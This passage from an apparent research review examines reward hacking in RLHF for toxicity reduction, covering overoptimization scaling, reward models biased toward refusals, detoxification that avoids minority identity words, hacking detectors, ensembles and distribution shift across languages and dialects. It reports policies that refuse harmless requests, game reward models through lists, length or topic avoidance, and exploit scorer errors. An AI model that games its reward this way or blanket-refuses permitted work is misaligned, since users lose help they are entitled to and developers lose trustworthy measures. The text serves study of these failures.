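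They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, √log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. Plain log *M* did almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, the full range tested, raises √log *M* by only 40%.

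The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers who allow less give up possible improvement, and those who allow more risk overoptimization. However, Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training policies, and they used a reward model to supply the preferences.

Both studies have a more basic limit that matters for toxicity. They treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they measure the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that this second gap also causes overoptimization, and it appears clearly in attempts to train harmless models.

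### Refusing everything

Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed slight displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

The scores fit this explanation. By the end of training, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness is easier to learn because a policy only has to recognise a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that", while being helpful requires a different good answer for every question.

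The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the comparisons showed what the model should avoid but little about what a very good response to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data contained few examples of this. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

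*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to this work, gives a further reason: crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. The assistant could also remain evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user had raised something objectionable. Some of the evasiveness therefore came from the crowdworkers' choices, which the reward model had learned correctly. This still counts as reward hacking if the true reward is what the developers and users wanted, but a reward model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices perfectly would not have prevented it.

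Reward models trained only on harmlessness data can strongly favor refusals. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and tested them on pairs of responses. The models trained only on harmlessness data chose correctly 98.67% of the time when the right response was to refuse, but only 5.76% of the time when it was to answer. In both cases, they almost always gave the refusal the higher score. A policy trained against one of these models could score well by refusing every request.

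Mixing in helpfulness data weakens this incentive without removing it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. All eight did better on safety questions where the correct response was to refuse (89% to 98%) than on those where it was to answer (45% to 86%). The test also varies the style of the responses, so a bias towards refusal may not explain the whole gap. Neither study trained a policy against these reward models, so the results show an incentive to refuse but not how much it would affect a policy.

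A model that refuses harmless requests can score almost perfectly on toxicity tests, so developers will notice this kind of reward hacking only if they also measure helpfulness.

### Avoiding words instead of insults

A policy can also lower its toxicity score by avoiding certain subjects. Suppose a scorer gives 0.05 to "My neighbour is a man who teaches maths" and 0.30 to "My neighbour is a gay man who teaches maths". Neither sentence is toxic, but a policy trained to lower the score would learn to leave out the word "gay". Its average score would fall even if it wrote as many insults as before.

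The numbers in this example are invented, but toxicity datasets do have this bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) explains that the toxic label in these datasets often correlates with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" and with features of African-American English. Detoxification methods then treat the words and the dialect as signs of toxicity and steer the model away from both.

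Xu and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. Detoxification raised perplexity far more on text that mentioned minority identities or was written in African-American English than on text in White-aligned English. The detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of prompts in African-American English, so speakers of the dialect would get a less capable model.

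*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a similar trade-off on RealToxicityPrompts. Basic methods effectively lowered the automatic scores, but the models became worse at modeling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters also often disagreed with the scorer about outputs that still received high toxicity scores. We would expect this from optimizing against an imperfect scorer. The training removes much of the text that scores high and that people also find toxic, so false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining high scores.

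Neither study used RLHF. One method in Xu and colleagues' study used a toxicity classifier to steer a model's choice of words as it wrote. RLHF would create the same incentive if the reward model had learned the same bias, which depends on the comparisons used to train it. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models for gender bias with sentences about 76 occupations. The scores differed at least as much between two words for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend", as between matching words for different genders. This is reassuring about gender, but the test did not cover religion, sexuality or dialect. RLHF could plausibly cause models to avoid minority identities, but the evidence is indirect.

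A scorer that relies on offensive words might also miss contempt expressed in polite language. Training against it would then change how a model expresses hostility without removing the hostility. We can't infer how common this is from Welbl and colleagues' finding about false alarms.

### Detecting hacking without a gold model

Real training has no gold score to show when quality starts to fall. Bai and colleagues looked for a substitute by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy against one and used the other only to check the results. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. This check can't detect every problem, because two reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

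*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck, which forces it to compress each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The training objective rewards the model for keeping information that predicts which response people preferred and penalises it for keeping anything else about the text. This is meant to discard features such as length when they are not what people cared about.

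Developers can also use the compressed representation to detect hacking. Miao and colleagues recorded where the fine-tuned model's responses lay in this space before reinforcement learning, then measured how far the new responses were from them. They used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the original responses vary in each direction. A shift of 3 units is large in a direction where responses normally vary by 1 unit and small where they vary by 10. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacked were consistently far from the original ones, and the share of such outliers rose sharply when hacking began. Developers could stop training when they see this rise, or subtract the distance from the reward as a penalty.

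Miao and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare their responses. The table shows how often their methods won and lost against the usual approach, a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | InfoRM, helpfulness prompts | InfoRM, harmlessness prompts | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
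| Llama 2 7B | 64.4% won, 9.9% lost | 34.9% won, 28.4% lost | 42.8% won, 16.1% lost |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% won, 9.1% lost | 37.6% won, 32.9% lost | 45.2% won, 20.2% lost |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1% won, 14.7% lost | 29.7% won, 37.8% lost | 33.9% won, 27.1% lost |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% won, 12.1% lost | 25.1% won, 27.3% lost | 42.1% won, 18.8% lost |

InfoRM was clearly better than the usual approach on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common, it was about as good, and slightly worse on two of the four models. It was consistently better on these prompts only with the distance penalty. Even with a better reward model, harmlessness training therefore still seems to need some limit on how far the policy can move.

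Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different policies. On held-out harmlessness comparisons, the standard Llama 2 reward model was right 72.3% of the time and InfoRM 72.7%. But when Miao and colleagues trained a policy against each without any penalty, the InfoRM policy won 63.6% of comparisons against the other on harmlessness prompts and lost 7.6%.

These results depend heavily on GPT-4, which both judged the responses and identified the hacked ones. Its instructions listed excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and wordy or repetitive text as signs of hacking, so the detector should be useful against blanket refusals. The instructions did not list avoidance of minority identities as a sign of hacking.

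### Editing a reward model after training

Liu and colleagues try to remove known weaknesses from a finished reward model. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that has a specific flaw, such as invented authority or a missing caveat. Most of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but each had weaknesses. When the hacked response left out necessary caveats, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

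The repair changes the last step of the reward model, which multiplies the internal state *h* by a fixed list of weights *w* to produce the score. For each type of flaw, Liu and colleagues took pairs on which the reward model was wrong and calculated the average difference in *h* between the hacked and the good responses, which gave them a direction for that flaw. They then took the part of *w* that points in those directions, multiplied it by a factor chosen for each reward model, and subtracted the result from *w*, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A factor of 1 would remove that part exactly, but the chosen factors ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edit subtracted more than the whole part.

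Suppose *h* has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for polish, and *w* is (2, 1). An accurate but plain answer, (1, 0), scores 2, while a polished but wrong answer, (0, 3), scores 3. Removing the polish direction changes *w* to (2, 0), and the scores become 2 and 0. Real directions don't separate this cleanly. Removing a general "style" direction alone did not help on average, so the flaws involve more than polish.

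On the types of flaw that the edit targeted, the eight models' average share of correct choices rose from 62% to 86%, according to the results for each model. (The paper's text gives a smaller average gain of 21.1 points.) Fine-tuning the reward models on examples of the same flaws raised the share to only about 70%. On the other types of flaw, five models improved and three became worse by up to 2 points.

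The edit requires few resources, but it can fix only flaws that someone has already found and collected examples of. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited reward models. Such training would keep pushing the policy toward high scores, and might expose flaws that the edit did not cover.

### Can developers keep hacking under control?

Casper and colleagues, in their 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which require something beyond it. They classed a reward model's failure to generalise from correct labels as tractable. They classed reward hacking as fundamental, because any imperfect reward model can be wrong somewhere and strong optimization tends to find those errors. Skalse and colleagues'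 theorem supports at least the claim that hacking is always possible.

Developers can use a hackable reward model if they stop optimizing before hacking does serious damage. In Gao and colleagues' curves, true quality improves over a long stretch of optimization before it falls. A KL penalty can keep the policy in that range, and Miao and colleagues' results suggest that this works. On harmlessness prompts with Llama 2, InfoRM's lead over the standard reward model was 56 points without a KL penalty and 6.5 points with one.

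A KL penalty does not improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Bai and colleagues used a small penalty that reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points for most of training, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

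New comparisons can improve the curve. Bai and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons of their latest policies' answers. This gave each new reward model more examples of high-scoring answers, on which earlier reward models had been least reliable. If training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. Four rounds would add about 1.4β*d*. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula's assumption that α and β stay the same from round to round.

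New comparisons help only if people choose what the developers want. More data from crowdworkers who favor evasive answers would make a policy more evasive, so Bai and colleagues planned to start asking crowdworkers to choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst.

Early stopping also requires a reliable way to tell when quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues could watch the gold score, but developers have no such score and must pay people to compare versions of the policy. A toxicity score is much cheaper, but it can keep improving while a policy learns to refuse harmless requests or avoid mentioning minorities.

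## What happens when text differs from the preference data?

A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but developers use it to score text that nobody has compared. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training comparisons and the cases the model later scores. When a shift occurs, the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons no longer shows how well it scores new text. The shift can come from the prompts, the responses, or the standard people use to judge them.

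### Prompts, responses and standards

Users may send prompts unlike any in the preference data. For example, the comparisons might cover requests for advice, stories and summaries, but a user pastes in forty messages from a quarrelling group chat and asks for the next one. The reward model was not trained to tell banter from abuse in that setting. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves that its training method's performance guarantee extends to new prompts, but only if the training prompts cover them well. The group chat would not meet that condition if the comparisons contained nothing like it.

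Responses can come to differ from the preference data even when users send ordinary prompts, because RLHF changes the policy. At the start, the policy writes answers much like the ones people compared. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable, and after enough steps the policy may mostly write answers of a kind that was rare in the comparisons. If a warm tone scores well, for example, the policy might start praising the user in every reply, including its reply to a hateful joke.

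Users may write prompts unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model may then score responses too high or too low. Training favours the responses whose scores are too high, so distribution shift can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

The standard for what counts as toxic may differ from the one in the preference data even when the text itself is familiar. A group may adopt a former slur as its own name after the comparisons were collected, or a model may be used in a country where people object to different things. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of caste-based slurs in South Asia, which systems trained on English often fail to recognise. Systems can also make the opposite error and rate harmless text as toxic. In *Harm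 Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out that automated systems can give well-known drag queens higher toxicity scores than white nationalists, and they blame systems that judge harm by vocabulary instead of by what a message does. More comparisons from the same people would not help when the standard has changed, because their labels would still follow the old one.

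### How a rare mistake becomes common

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training data and still produce a bad policy. Suppose one in 1,000 responses in the preference data is a politely worded insult. The reward model gives these insults a score of 1, although they deserve −5, and correctly gives every ordinary answer a 0. Only about 0.2% of the comparisons include an insult, so the reward model could get them all wrong and still be 99.8% accurate.

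Suppose the policy starts with the same share of insults and training finds the optimal solution to the RLHF objective. This solution multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Share of insults | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.007 | −0.04 |
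| 0.2 | 13% | 0.13 | −0.65 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 | −4.8 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its average error is 0.006 points on the preference data but 5.7 points on the answers of the last policy, because that policy writes insults 957 times as often. In general, if *D* is the distribution of responses in the preference data and π is the trained policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)} \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{error}]$$

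A reward model's low error on the preference data guarantees a low error after training only if the policy can't make any kind of answer much more common than it was in the data. The rarer a misjudged kind of answer is in the data, the less it lowers the measured accuracy and the more its share of answers can increase during training.

The KL penalty gives only limited protection because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before. Making an answer 1,000 times as probable adds a penalty of about 6.9β, or 0.7 points when β is 0.1, so the penalty is outweighed if the reward model overrates the answer by one point. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which studies training on a fixed set of preference data, proves that many methods with this type of penalty still suffer from reward hacking.

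Real training is less efficient than the ideal solution. A policy can learn to write more insults only if it sometimes writes one during training, which is likely if the chance of an insult is one in 1,000 and very unlikely if it is one in a billion. The policy may therefore never produce some of the text that the reward model misjudges most badly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers. Random gibberish scored low, however, and finding the kind that scored high took a deliberate search.

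### Reward models that agree until training begins

Preference data doesn't fully determine how a reward model will score unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, demonstrated this by training many reward models that differed only by chance. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text the model sees. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this for several tasks and three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

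The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they were right 69.2% of the time on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers could be about equally good. The scores are stronger evidence of a problem, because each reward model scored its own top-ranked answers higher than the other models did. This gap was widest between models from different pretraining runs, and it also appeared in larger reward models. During RLHF on a summarization task, the reward models increasingly disagreed in how they ranked the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The policy was learning to produce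 outputs that one particular reward model scored highly but the others did not.

These results also weaken Bai and colleagues' check for reward hacking, which used a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models had base models trained on the same pretraining data. They could therefore share errors, and the check may have understated the amount of hacking.

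### Why ensembles help but do not end hacking

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and give another answer 1 each. Four of the five score the first answer higher. A cautious way to combine the scores is to subtract their standard deviation from their mean, which gives −1 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The second answer ranks higher because all five models gave it the same score.

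The scores have to be comparable before they can be combined, but the usual training does not ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

"Helping or Herding?" tested two kinds of ensemble, each made of five reward models. On the summarization task, a larger reward model compared the best of 64 outputs with an ordinary output from the fine-tuned model. The best output won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the choice was made by an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% when the members came from different pretraining runs. When a policy was trained with RLHF against a single reward model, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward was still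 rising. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, this happened only when the members were of the smallest size.

That judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could make the same mistakes. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on the data, showed more reward hacking in the RLHF policies. Evaluating a policy with a reward model trained on the same comparisons is therefore likely to miss some reward hacking.

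Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several examples by looking at what the trained policies wrote:

- About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected responses. After RLHF against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did.
- People slightly preferred longer summaries. RLHF doubled the length of the summaries, and it also doubled the length of the longest sequence they shared with the source text.
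- When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

In each case all the members gave a high score, so their scores didn't reveal any uncertainty. Disagreement between members is a good measure of uncertainty about close calls within familiar data. Far from that data, the members may all extend the same pattern in the same direction, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

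Later designs try to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some in which the members share most of their weights and others that average the weights of several reward models into one. These designs may have a drawback, since Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models with more in common also share more errors. For toxicity, the shared errors could come from the labels. If people too often marked text that mentions gay or Muslim people as toxic, every member of an ensemble would learn to do the same, whatever its random seed.

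### Translated prompts and translated responses

Eisenstein and colleagues studied responses that changed because of training. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and responses separately to find out which matters more. They used one open reward model and human comparisons between summaries, where the prompt was the text to be summarized. To create the shift, they machine-translated prompts or responses into French, Spanish and German and kept the original human verdicts.

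They measured both accuracy and calibration. A reward model's scores for two responses imply a probability that people prefer the first. The model is well calibrated if, for example, the choices it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The rows with translated text are averages over the three languages.

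| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompt, and it also made the model overconfident. When both were translated, the model lost more than a third of its advantage over random guessing, which would be right half the time.

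The small effect of the prompt may be due more to the task than to reward models in general. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompt was completely random. Evidently, the reward model could often pick the better summary without using the source text, perhaps because good summaries tend to be better written. That shortcut would work less well for toxicity, where a reply such as "you deserved it" may be a compliment or an attack depending on the prompt.

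The random changes also showed that a reward model's confidence can be more misleading after a moderate shift than after an extreme one. When responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was often wrong with high confidence. With heavily garbled responses, confidence fell sharply too, and the model was better calibrated than on normal text. The translated responses behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, which is in the overconfident range. LeVine and colleagues suspect that the reward model treats French or German as slightly odd English because it saw many languages in pretraining.

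They also tried to detect shifted text from the scores alone, by checking whether both scores in a pair were unusually low. Given one familiar example and one fully translated example, this method would pick out the translated one about 77% of the time. If only the prompt was translated, it would do so about 63% of the time. That is better than guessing but too unreliable for deciding which scores to trust.

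The experiment covers one reward model, three well-resourced European languages and no toxic text. Translation errors may also account for part of the drop. If a clumsy translation makes the better of two summaries the worse one, the original preference label no longer applies, and the reward model's reasonable choice counts as an error.

### Dialects of English

Dialects make it possible to test distribution shift without translating text into another language. Lucas and colleagues ran 20 safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, on standard American English and 50 other dialects. Their best classifier without further training, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an accuracy of 82.8% on standard American English and an average of 67.1% across the dialects. Its accuracy on African American, Jamaican and Nigerian English was close to that average. The lowest accuracy was 55.6%, on White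 Zimbabwean English, which suggests that distance from the training text matters regardless of the speakers' social position.

Showing the classifiers eight examples in the prompt reduced the gap from 15.7 points to 1.8, but mainly by lowering their accuracy on standard American English to 67.7%. That would leave accuracy on the dialects at about 66%, no better than before. Fine-tuning on dialect text raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although for six dialects a gap of 5.6 to 6.4 points remained in the share of harmful text that the classifiers missed.

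Lucas and colleagues conclude from this remaining gap that later training can't fully make up for what pretraining left out. Their results support this conclusion for the six dialects. But suitable training data also removed nearly all of the difference in overall accuracy, which is more hopeful than the paper's argument suggests.

The size of the problem depends on the task. In a related test, *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects and found that F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses, fell by only 1.4% to 3.6% on human-written text. Neither test used reward models, which compare two responses to the same prompt. If both responses are in the same dialect, some of the bias against that dialect may cancel out.

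### RLHF compared with imitation

RLHF can still handle new prompts better than supervised fine-tuning alone. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Some models learned to summarize Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. Others learned to follow instructions and were then tested on instructions from other sources, including requests with several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

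RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new prompts, and its advantage tended to grow as the prompts became less familiar. The result was less clear on some measures, because a model can score higher than another on new prompts even if its score drops more between familiar prompts and new ones.

This is compatible with the failures described above. Kirk and colleagues changed the prompts but used a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting model, so they did not test what happens when training moves the responses far from the preference data. Training with a reward model can also work better than training on examples to copy, even if the reward model is wrong about some responses.

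The advantage may be partly due to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning could match or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks if the training prompts were varied and the examples included reasoning steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on a carefully mixed dataset can even generalise better. How well a method handles new prompts therefore depends heavily on its data, and Kirk and colleagues' result may not hold against the best supervised training.

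RLHF also made the models' outputs less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logical content. Diversity fell substantially among answers to the same prompt, and less between answers to different prompts.

Less variety can make a model look less toxic than it is. A 3% chance of toxicity per continuation gives a toxicity probability of 53% only if the 25 continuations are independent. If the model wrote the same continuation all 25 times, the figure would be 3%, although the same share of its output would be toxic. Part of RLHF's improvement on such metrics could therefore come from repetition. Average toxicity doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to report it alongside the others.

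### Collecting new comparisons

When new responses differ from the preference data, the most direct remedy is to have people compare them and train a new reward model on the results, as Bai and colleagues did repeatedly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the same cycle with a larger reward model instead of crowdworkers.

In the polite-insult example, only about 20 of the first 10,000 comparisons would pair an insult with an ordinary answer. Once 96% of the policy's answers are insults, about 830 of the next 10,000 would, giving a new reward model plenty of evidence that people dislike insults. But over 9,000 would compare two insults and show only which is less bad. It is more efficient to collect new comparisons before the policy has changed so much, or to pair its answers with those of an earlier version.

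Each round needs more human judgements, and it corrects only the errors that have become common enough to appear in the sample. The new reward model will have rare errors of its own, which can surface in the next round of training. New comparisons also help with unfamiliar prompts only if developers collect them on prompts that users send. If a standard has changed, developers need judgements from people who hold the new one. More judgements from contractors who have never heard a caste-based slur would not help a reward model recognise it.

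## Why would English preference data make both problems worse?

A reward model trained on English comparisons faces a large distribution shift when it scores an answer in Hausa, a West African language with about 77 million speakers but little digital text. Its scores should be less reliable than in English, so a policy trained on them should have more errors to exploit. This is the usual argument that English preference data makes both problems worse, and it depends on four premises.

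| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Most preference data is in English. | Developers have plenty of comparisons in other languages but have not published them. |
| Text in other languages is unfamiliar to the reward model. | The model represents a sentence in much the same way whatever its language. |
| The reward model's errors on that text follow patterns that training can exploit. | The errors are random, or every answer gets nearly the same score. |
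| Training moves the policy far enough in those languages to reach the errors. | Training uses mostly English prompts and hardly changes what the policy writes in other languages. |

People who compare answers in English may not recognise abuse that is obvious to speakers of another language. A reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would also fail to penalise that abuse, even in text similar to its training data.

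### How English is the data?

The best-known preference datasets are in English. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. If the share was the same among its roughly 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, at most about 1,300 of them were in other languages. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are also in English, so Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, had to machine-translate them to train a reward model on other languages. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, did much the same with 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset of about 61,000.

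The premise is harder to check for commercial models. Shen and colleagues note that Meta did not disclose which languages were in the safety data for the Llama 2 chat models, and Lucas and colleagues point out that developers usually do not even list the languages a model supports. A company could hold large collections of Hindi or Arabic comparisons that nobody outside it has seen.

Counts of published studies don't show which languages preference data is in, although they are often used as a substitute for that information. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of language model safety from 2018 to 2025 and classed 189 of them, or 91%, as English-only or English-dominant. Their database searches required a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", which would exclude most English-only work, so the share across all safety research is probably higher. The 189 also seem to include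 some studies that covered well-resourced languages such as Chinese or French, because the other 18 are those that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The count is still good evidence that researchers rarely test low-resource languages.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were exclusively in English. Many safety datasets are used for testing and contain no comparisons, so this figure also doesn't show how much preference data is in English. In the paper's own review of datasets that go beyond English, about 90% included at least one language from Joshi and colleagues' best-resourced class, and about 8% included one from the least-resourced class.

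### Scores that carry no information

In another language, a reward model may be no better than a coin toss at telling a good answer from a bad one. Best-of-2 sampling shows what this would mean for toxicity. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are toxic and the reward model chooses between two of them. Both are toxic 4% of the time, both are harmless 64% of the time, and one of each turns up 32% of the time. The reward model makes a difference only in these mixed pairs. If it picks the harmless answer in a share *p* of them, the chosen answer is toxic with probability

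$$0.04 + 0.32\,(1-p)$$

| Mixed pairs judged correctly | Chosen answers that are toxic |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 90% | 7.2% |
| 65% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 20% |

At 50% accuracy, a reward model doesn't change the toxic share, whether it chooses between two answers or among a hundred. A perfect reward model choosing among only four answers would cut the share to 0.16%. The accuracies in the last two rows are close to those that Shen and colleagues measured for one reward model in high-resource and low-resource languages.

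Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, but in reinforcement learning the size of the differences between them matters too. The algorithm makes an answer more probable when its score is above the policy's average. If all the answers score about the same, the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce, even when the scores rank them correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. They define reward variance as the average squared difference between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

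$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models, using a stronger reward model's scores as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfect ranking than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83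 and with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificially compressed model. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could fall because of reward hacking.

Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. They did not compare languages, but scores could likewise be widely spread in English and nearly identical in Hausa. Similar scores would slow training and also reduce how much the policy changes in the end. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective with β at 0.1, a score difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by about 148, while a difference of 0.05 multiplies them by only 1.65. A policy whose Hausa answers all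 got similar scores would therefore stay close to its starting point in Hausa and keep most of its original toxicity.

This is a serious failure, because the training would give Hausa speakers little protection. But it isn't reward hacking, because the policy has little to exploit in scores that barely vary or vary at random.

Low accuracy does not prove that the scores are random, however. A reward model that always prefers the longer of two Hausa answers will be right on about half the mixed pairs, like a coin toss, if toxic answers are longer as often as they are shorter. But a policy trained on its scores will learn to write longer and longer answers. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would also have to look at what the scores depend on or train a policy and see what it writes.

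### Errors that follow a pattern

Reward hacking requires errors that consistently favour some kind of answer. For example, if a reward model gave higher scores to Hausa answers that contained English words, a policy could raise its score by mixing the two languages.

Gao and colleagues' formula for the gain in true quality from best-of-*n* sampling, *d*(α − β*d*), shows how such errors could make training that works in English harmful in other languages. They attribute a lower α to random noise in the scores, and β mostly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data.

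The table uses the earlier invented example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, as the English case and adds two versions of another language. In one, the scores follow true quality only half as strongly, and in the other, the exploitable errors do twice as much harm.

| Distance *d* | English (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Weaker signal (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | Costlier errors (α = 1, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
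| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.50 |

The English curve peaks at *d* = 2, so a developer who tuned the amount of training on English would stop there. In both versions of the other language, the best stopping point is *d* = 1, and the whole gain is gone by *d* = 2. If the developer went slightly past the English peak, English users would lose little, but speakers of the other language would get worse answers than before any training.

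If the scores carried no information and had no exploitable pattern, α and β would both be zero. The curve would be flat, and training would neither help nor do damage. Reward hacking may therefore be a greater risk in languages where the reward model is partly accurate than in languages where its scores are random, so the two problems may not both get steadily worse as a language's resources shrink.

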